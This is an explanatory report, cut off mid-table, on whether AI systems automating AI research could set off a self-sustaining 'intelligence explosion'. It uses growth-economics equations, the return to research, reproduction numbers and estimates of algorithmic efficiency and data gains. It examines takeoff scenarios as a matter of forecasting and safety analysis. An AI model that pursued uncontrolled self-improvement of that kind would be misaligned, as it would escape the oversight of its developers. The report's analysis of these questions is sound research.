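# Whether AI Research Could Produce an Open-Ended Takeoff: Models of Moderate and Rapid Acceleration

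## What drives AI progress, and what a takeoff would be

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces more capable or cheaper AI systems. Until about 2025, people did almost all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they also run experiments and suggest new ones. A system that speeds up AI R&D brings forward a better system, which can speed up the work again. If this feedback loop became strong enough to keep accelerating AI progress, the result would be a takeoff. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen. Some expect AI to speed up progress modestly, while others expect years of progress to fit into months.

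### Compute, data and researchers

AI progress comes from two kinds of work, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. The first is using more computing power and data with much the same methods. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. The second is improving the software, which covers the model's architecture, its training algorithm, the selection of its data, and the prompts and tools used with the finished system.

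AI companies use computing power, or compute, for three purposes: training the final model (training compute), testing research ideas (experiment compute), and running finished models, including those that do research (inference compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest.

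Inference compute matters for a takeoff because it sets how many AI researchers a company can run at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate this number in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI R&D tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

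The remaining drivers of AI progress are data and human researchers. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Companies have turned to synthetic data and to tasks, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Human researchers still choose most of the problems and judge the results.

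Most of these inputs have grown fast for reasons that have little to do with AI improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Investors funded much of that growth.

Economists who model AI R&D usually measure the software side by algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips for a month to train a model to a certain test score. If a better method reaches the same score in a month with 500 chips, A has doubled. The company can then train the same model with half the chips, or use all 1,000 for a month to train a model that would have required 2,000 with the old method. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures,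 the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months.

A single number for efficiency cannot fully describe software progress. Some software advances give a model new uses. Forethought's example is training on human feedback, which turned programs that imitated internet text into assistants. Other methods help only in very large training runs, so a measurement of A at one scale may be wrong at another.

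### Labour uplift and the pace of progress

Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve overall. Reports about AI companies often quote labour uplift, and readers easily mistake it for the pace of progress.

Uplift is hard to measure because people who have AI tools also do work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore asked technical workers separately about the speed of their work and about its value to their team. Speeding up one task also speeds up the whole job by a smaller factor. If coding took half of a researcher's day and AI makes it almost instant, the other half still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the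 whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of the company's own use of AI, reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude, the company's AI model, was writing most of the code.

The pace of progress rises even less than labour uplift, since labour is only one input to research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula to calculate that this would mean a labour uplift of the square root of eight, or 2.83, if coding used to take half of research time and AI helped with nothing else. Kwa then uses a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of R&D equals labour uplift to the power 0.55 times the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of progress by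 only 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

These exponents are guesses, some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and AI-written code may be wordier than the code it replaces. But whatever the exact figures, there is a gap between the two quantities whenever extra labour with the same compute yields less than proportional progress.

Buying more chips also speeds up a company's progress, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. Anthropic's safety policy takes this into account. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two requirements in the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration: capabilities must advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of AI R&D must plausibly be the cause.

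### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make.

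The argument relies on repetition, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in premises and identified what he called the proportionality thesis as its most crucial assumption. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers is sympathetic to the argument, but also shows how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good supposed, but together the gains never exceed about 21 per cent of the starting level.

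Critics have looked for evidence that machine design behaves this way. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares machine design to chess, where more computing power brings diminishing returns, and concludes that Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

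This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used. Chalmers concedes that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail for some rescaling of it, such as its logarithm. Conversely, a linear rise in chess ratings may correspond to an exponential rise in something else. Recent models mostly avoid this problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency and how much research AI can do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says these models therefore describe an "efficiency explosion". He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

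Good's argument still has a missing step when progress is measured this way, because progress can slow down even if AI does all of the research. Suppose a company's AI researchers do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips, and that they take six months to double efficiency, which lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If ideas get so much harder to find that each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second doubling will take nine months and the third thirteen and a half. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, progress will accelerate, with the second doubling taking four and a half months and the third just under three and a half.

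Chips can also run short, because twice as many AI researchers may have to share the same supply for their experiments. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers are waiting for it. They judge that a software-driven explosion could overcome these frictions, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

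Cunningham and colleagues separate several ideas that writers on the subject often run together.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | The output of a system today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. |
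| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. |

Feedback loops are common. Better chips run better tools for designing chips, and this has not led to explosive growth. Automatability is a much stronger condition than the existence of a feedback loop, but it describes only what AI could do. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people in the job, and even complete automation might not accelerate progress. Progress accelerates only if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting all the feedback effects. Below that threshold growth slows, and exactly at it growth is exponential at a steady rate.

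The definition of self-sustaining acceleration excludes growth in outside inputs because compute is growing so quickly, and acceleration that depends on buying chips ends when the buying stops. Under the rule Kwa uses, tripling compute in a year multiplies research input by about 1.6, even with no contribution from AI labour.

If the first doubling of AI capability takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability doubles infinitely many times within four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit would intervene, and the question is how far above the starting point it lies. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean years of advances compressed into months or less, and treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven one.

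An open-ended takeoff is self-sustaining acceleration that continues through many doublings, until it reaches a limit far above the starting point. A short burst of rapid progress is not enough. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if chips run at 50 per cent of their possible efficiency, AI could improve the relevant code very quickly and still gain only a factor of two.

Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for nearly all of this, so whether it had begun by mid-2026 depends on the definition. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI merely helping to speed up AI research, of which Anthropic reported early signs. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that none yet existed. Ord uses it for both, and for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

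### Moderate and rapid models

In a moderate acceleration model, AI speeds up AI progress by a bounded factor or by one that fades. If the factor settles at three, ten years of progress take three years and four months, and the next ten take just as long. In a rapid acceleration model, AI compresses many years of progress into one year or less, usually through self-sustaining acceleration. Many rapid models rely on a software-only loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Companies can use better software almost immediately, but they have to wait for factories and construction to get better hardware. A wider loop, in which AI earns money that buys more chips, would add to the effect more slowly.

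Moderate and rapid models can describe the present identically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That factor of two could be roughly where the acceleration settles, as in a moderate model, or a point on the way up, as in a rapid one. Cotra takes the second possibility seriously, since a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

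Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution to AI research is large enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift over that period, which is probably too high, and even that comes to only about 9 per cent a point. This figure is below the threshold, but it is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity had reached only 1.5 times its starting level after the first ten points and 4 times after the last six, each of those six would have raised it by about 18 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per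 point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Whether a bounded speed-up today rules out an open-ended takeoff later depends on what sets the bound. If the bound comes from tasks that AI cannot yet do, it lifts when AI learns to do them. A shortage of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could both persist after full automation, but either might only slow the feedback loop. To rule out a takeoff, they would have to keep the loop too weak to sustain acceleration at every later stage too.

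## The equation that decides whether progress feeds on itself

The standard test of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration comes from the economics of growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a permanently higher rate. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised countries, and modified the model so that it did. In the notation now common in work on AI, the central equation is:

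Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Jones used A to mean an economy's stock of ideas, but in models of AI R&D it means algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ ("A dot") is how much A rises per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Two teams may chase the same idea, and large groups spend time on coordination, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

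The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives computer chips as an example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives a β of about 3.

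Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate:

Ȧ ÷ A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

A fixed team makes shrinking percentage gains, because A^β keeps growing while L^λ stays the same. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. When L doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and A can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before the growth rate falls back to its earlier level. Each doubling of research effort therefore allows λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the return to research, r. Forethought defines r using cumulative research effort instead of current effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, both take the same time to double.

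With human researchers, the equation leads to steady growth and no takeoff. In the long run, A grows at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers, which ultimately depends on population. Jones doubts that better researchers could take the place of more researchers. Education makes a researcher more productive by some fixed amount, but to replace growth in numbers it would have to keep raising productivity by the same percentage forever.

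### From human researchers to AI researchers

AI changes the result because better algorithms themselves supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Ord sets out the usual next step, which is to write the amount of research labour as:

L = C × A

If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Every AI researcher benefits at once, since any number of them can run on the same improved algorithm. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

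Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of:

Ȧ ÷ A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A now appears only once on the right, and the sign of λ − β settles what happens. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Since r is λ divided by β, the dividing line is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. That also equals 1 at the dividing line but differs from λ/β everywhere else, so figures from different papers are easy to mix up.)

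The substitution treats two kinds of efficiency as one. The variable A measures savings in the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run it. Forethought roughly estimates that both have been doubling about every six months, which makes the substitution reasonable for past data, but they may not keep improving together.

### Ten doublings at three speeds

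Suppose λ is 0.6. Each doubling of A gives the company twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of A by 1.52, but it also makes new ideas harder to find. If β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2, the added difficulty divides the growth rate by 1.41. The extra labour slightly outweighs this, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.8, so that r is 0.75, the added difficulty divides the growth rate by 1.74. This outweighs the extra labour, so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

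| Case | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | 1.2 | 12 months | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| Fading | 0.75 | 12 months | 42 months | 242 months |
| Fading, but ten times faster at the start | 0.75 | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | 24 months |

The last case has the same r as the second but a higher δ × C^λ. More chips would raise it, though with λ at 0.6, starting ten times faster would take about 46 times as many. Extra chips speed up every doubling by the same factor, so the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same.

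Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. The fast but fading process completes them in two years, while the self-sustaining one takes seven and a half. Each doubling takes less time in the fading process until the thirteenth. If r stayed constant, the self-sustaining process would overtake the fading one only after more than eleven years, when efficiency had risen nearly two-million-fold.

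How fast progress goes and whether it sustains itself are therefore separate questions. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration from this loop, but progress could still be rapid over the next two years. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Progress slows from the start, yet efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including new hardware. If r were 3 instead, the first five doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

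The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Forethought's figures leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 3, each doubling then takes 63 per cent as long as the last, but if λ is 0.6, it takes 76 per cent as long.

An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but Forethought suggests people could keep progress near a steady rate without intending to. They might slow AI development when it seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

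### Several feedback loops at once

Jones's equation contains two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how easy the next ones are, and better algorithms provide more AI labour. AI companies have other loops, such as the wider one through revenue and chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule that uses elasticities to combine loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

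The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the loops together. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1.

In Jones's equation, the direct effect of past discoveries has an elasticity of 1 − β. In the labour loop, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases AI labour by 1 per cent, which increases discovery by λ per cent, so the loop has a strength of 1 × λ. The two effects add up to 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, as before. In the table, this sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for the self-sustaining case and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for the fading cases.

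Because the factors in a loop are multiplied together, one low factor weakens the whole loop. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increased research labour by only half a per cent, because people still did part of the work. The labour loop in the self-sustaining case would drop from 0.6 to 0.3 and the total to 0.8, so progress would fade even though λ and β had not changed.

Cunningham and colleagues split the labour loop into more links. Efficiency raises AI capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort produces new algorithms. In their version of the condition, the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return to research (r), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. The threshold for r is therefore 1 only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort.

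This also explains their threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take r to be about 1, and in their data a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 4.5 points must roughly double research effort. If r were 1.2, the threshold would fall to about 13 per cent per point, and if r were 0.75, it would rise to about 20 per cent.

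Only capabilities that help with AI research belong in this chain. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broader capabilities. AI might become superhuman at optimising code, where a program can check each result, but still lack the data to improve at other kinds of work. Efficiency would then pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but the effect on the economy would be much smaller than the word "takeoff" suggests.

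Economic loops can push the total over the threshold when software alone would fall short. When Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in the condition, they divide its terms by β, so a fully automated software loop contributes r to the total. If r is 0.75, software progress fades when the stock of chips is fixed. But growth would accelerate if the loops that run through revenue, chips and data together added more than 0.25, bringing the total above 1. In one of these loops, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for larger training runs, which produce more capable AI even without better algorithms. The calculation assumes that stocks of chips and data grow in proportion to output.

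*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general theory behind this. It simulates an economy calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In this model, growth becomes infinite within six years with little contribution from the other loops, though the result depends on software research being fully automated from the start.

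### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

The gain, a, is how strongly an increase in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development if there are no obstacles. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly research gets harder as capability advances.

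If capability is the logarithm of A, this is Jones's model with one added term, χ, the share of the gain that gets through. The gain equals λ, the hardening rate equals β, and R equals r when χ is 1. In the self-sustaining case above, r is 1.2, but if a fifth of the gain were lost because reviewers could not keep up or new methods failed in large training runs, R would be 0.96 and progress would fade. Because χ doesn't measure the AI's autonomy, it can be high at a company where people check and adopt AI's ideas efficiently, and low at one where AI works alone but most of its output fails testing.

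Burtsev also separates speed from self-amplification, but with a different argument. More researchers or more compute increase the monthly gains and the monthly hardening equally, so they cancel out of R. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for R to be above 1. A company could cross the threshold without noticing, because at first the effect looks like ordinary acceleration. To detect the crossing, researchers would have to estimate the gain and the hardening over successive generations of AI systems, because the slope of a benchmark chart would not be enough.

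The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly gains are amplified. In Burtsev's model, a small extra improvement grows by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain of 1 per cent grows to at most 1.44 per cent after a year.

R can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at either one also produces an improvement 0.4 times as large at the other. A 1 per cent gain at both then produces a 1.1 per cent gain at both in the next cycle. Improvements can spread between companies through published research, shared software and people changing jobs. A company that measured only its own loop would miss these effects.

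### Why the answer can change

The worked example keeps r constant from the first doubling to the last. This assumes that research gets harder by the same factor with every doubling of efficiency, and that extra AI researchers are always as useful as before. Taken literally, the self-sustaining case would reach infinite efficiency after 179 months, so the model must stop applying before then. (Equations of a different form give accelerating growth that never becomes infinite.)

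Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that elasticities are constant. Their test applies to one moment, and a total above 1 may produce only a temporary growth spurt. In their example, the computing costs of two processes add up, and AI improves only one of them. Suppose each process accounts for half of the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, and A rises by a factor of 1.8. That process is now only 9 per cent of the remaining cost, and further progress on it can never raise A above twice its starting value. The spurt ends unless AI can also improve the other process.

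Progress could also stall if new algorithms work only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising A further has no effect until training compute grows. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing, and a company short of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that don't need more compute.

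Burtsev simulated what happens when research gets steadily harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. The model places today's capability at 0 and the limit at 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and far more capable AI at 0.8. Without feedback, AI reaches those two levels after 24 and 96 years. With a weak gain, R never reaches 1, but AI still reaches the higher level after 74 years. With a moderate gain, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches the human level, which it does after 13 years. With a gain five times larger, AI reaches the human level after four and a half years and the higher level less than six months later, before R falls below 1. These runs show that a temporary acceleration can still take AI most of the way to the limit. The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour.

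R may not stay below 1 either. In Burtsev's model, R rises immediately when a new architecture or training method raises the limit, so several bursts of acceleration could follow one another. Research effort can also become more responsive to capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They offer a way to estimate this response from company accounts. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the response equals the share of R&D spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a figure for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Rough and dated estimates put that figure between 0.15 and 0.3 for each point of the capabilities index. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their R&D budgets on running AI researchers to reach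 the 15 per cent threshold. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

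## How much algorithms improve for each unit of research effort

Whether a software-only loop can sustain itself depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this method to the US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27, so each doubling of research effort raised productivity by about a fifth.

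In AI, efficiency and research effort both grow so fast that r has to be calculated with logarithms. If efficiency triples in a year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 divided by ln 2, or about 1.6. The method works best when both quantities grow at steady exponential rates. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, and the published estimates of efficiency growth alone differ enough to put r above or below 1.

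### How fast efficiency has grown

Most calculations of r start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They added terms that let the same size and amount of text give better performance each year. On their best fit, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from five to fourteen months, or from a factor of 5.3 a year down to 1.8.

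This method assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, later called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the fit can't separate how much of their lead comes from compute and how much from methods. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill that Ho cites, the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

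Later estimates also try to cover post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an improvement by a factor of 3.5 a year, from a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Epoch AI lists the same study at a factor of 3 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 40, which is so wide that the difference between 3 and 3.5 hardly matters.

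Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This draws on a survey of earlier estimates, some from statistical models and others from a simpler method that measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell over the years. One analysis of the simpler kind found a median of 16-fold a year. But each trend line rests on a handful of models, so a single pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that efficiency improves 244-million-fold in a year.

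The guess of 10 also allows for gains in post-training. Early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a trend. Benchmarks may also overstate progress, since developers can tune models to do well on them.

Simpler checks support algorithmic gains of several times a year, but less than 10 times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of prices for open models that found about 3 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

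### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two models' algorithms are fairly similar. Part of the explanation may be that a few innovations save a larger share of compute the more compute a developer uses.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute newer methods save by training small models with old and new methods. They started with a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Compared with the LSTM, the standard architecture before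 the transformer appeared in 2017, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. With the compute developers used in 2017, the gap would be about 77-fold, and at 2023 levels it would be 352-fold, even for a transformer without the later improvements.

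A change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data when training transformers added a further factor of 3.7 by 2023. The advice from a 2020 study was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The advantage of the newer rule also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the older advice until 2022, though they say it is unclear what many developers did.

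The remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6. Total efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.1 a year. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone for 72 per cent. Ho and colleagues attributed about 20 per cent to the transformer. For a developer with about a millionth of the compute of 2023's models, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

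These figures rely on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to the 10^22 assumed for 2023, more than a hundred thousand times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues make the difference in scaling between the architectures 25 per cent larger or smaller, the two innovations still account for most of the gain. But the total gain they estimate is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for the same period. Better data or innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test could explain the gap.

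If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, halve the compute a transformer needs at any scale. Suppose a developer keeps this design unchanged and trains a larger model every year. The developer's efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but does not rise when compared with an ordinary transformer.

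If we divide efficiency growth by growth in research effort, we attribute all of these gains to research. But a developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and then stopped adding compute would have kept a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM and missed the rise to several hundred-fold. A software-only loop also has a fixed stock of chips, so its AI researchers would have to find new methods to replace the gains that once came from larger training runs.

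For this reason, Epoch AI thinks that existing estimates overstate r and that a software-driven explosion is less likely than they imply. One could still happen if AI researchers found many methods that save compute at every scale, or an architecture that makes much better use of the same compute. Epoch AI expects both to be hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. This argument is weaker if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, developers who expected ever more compute had little reason to look for them.

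### Better data

Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) for this point. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web text. They now process that text heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has reported revenue of more than $1 billion.

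Some of the largest reductions in compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher. In a takeoff, it could allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, but making those researchers more capable would require other methods.

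In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two sources of progress experimentally by comparing model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han caution against concluding that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data engineering, though a naive reading of their results suggests it.

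Other evidence is mixed on how much progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no experiments on data, note that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Some studies in Epoch AI's survey tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But capabilities improved in the year before the survey without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new attention mechanisms, new training methods, and the recent success of reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning works partly because better-trained models now succeed often enough to learn from their successes.

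If much of the progress comes from data, that lowers r only to the extent that people or the outside world have to supply the data. A company that pays human experts to write examples gets no more of them when its algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help design the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests that better practice tasks might be enough for a software-driven explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

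### Estimates of r by field

To get from efficiency to r, researchers also need the growth of research effort, and they often use the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in. Forethought collects central estimates for five kinds of software from work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's group at Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
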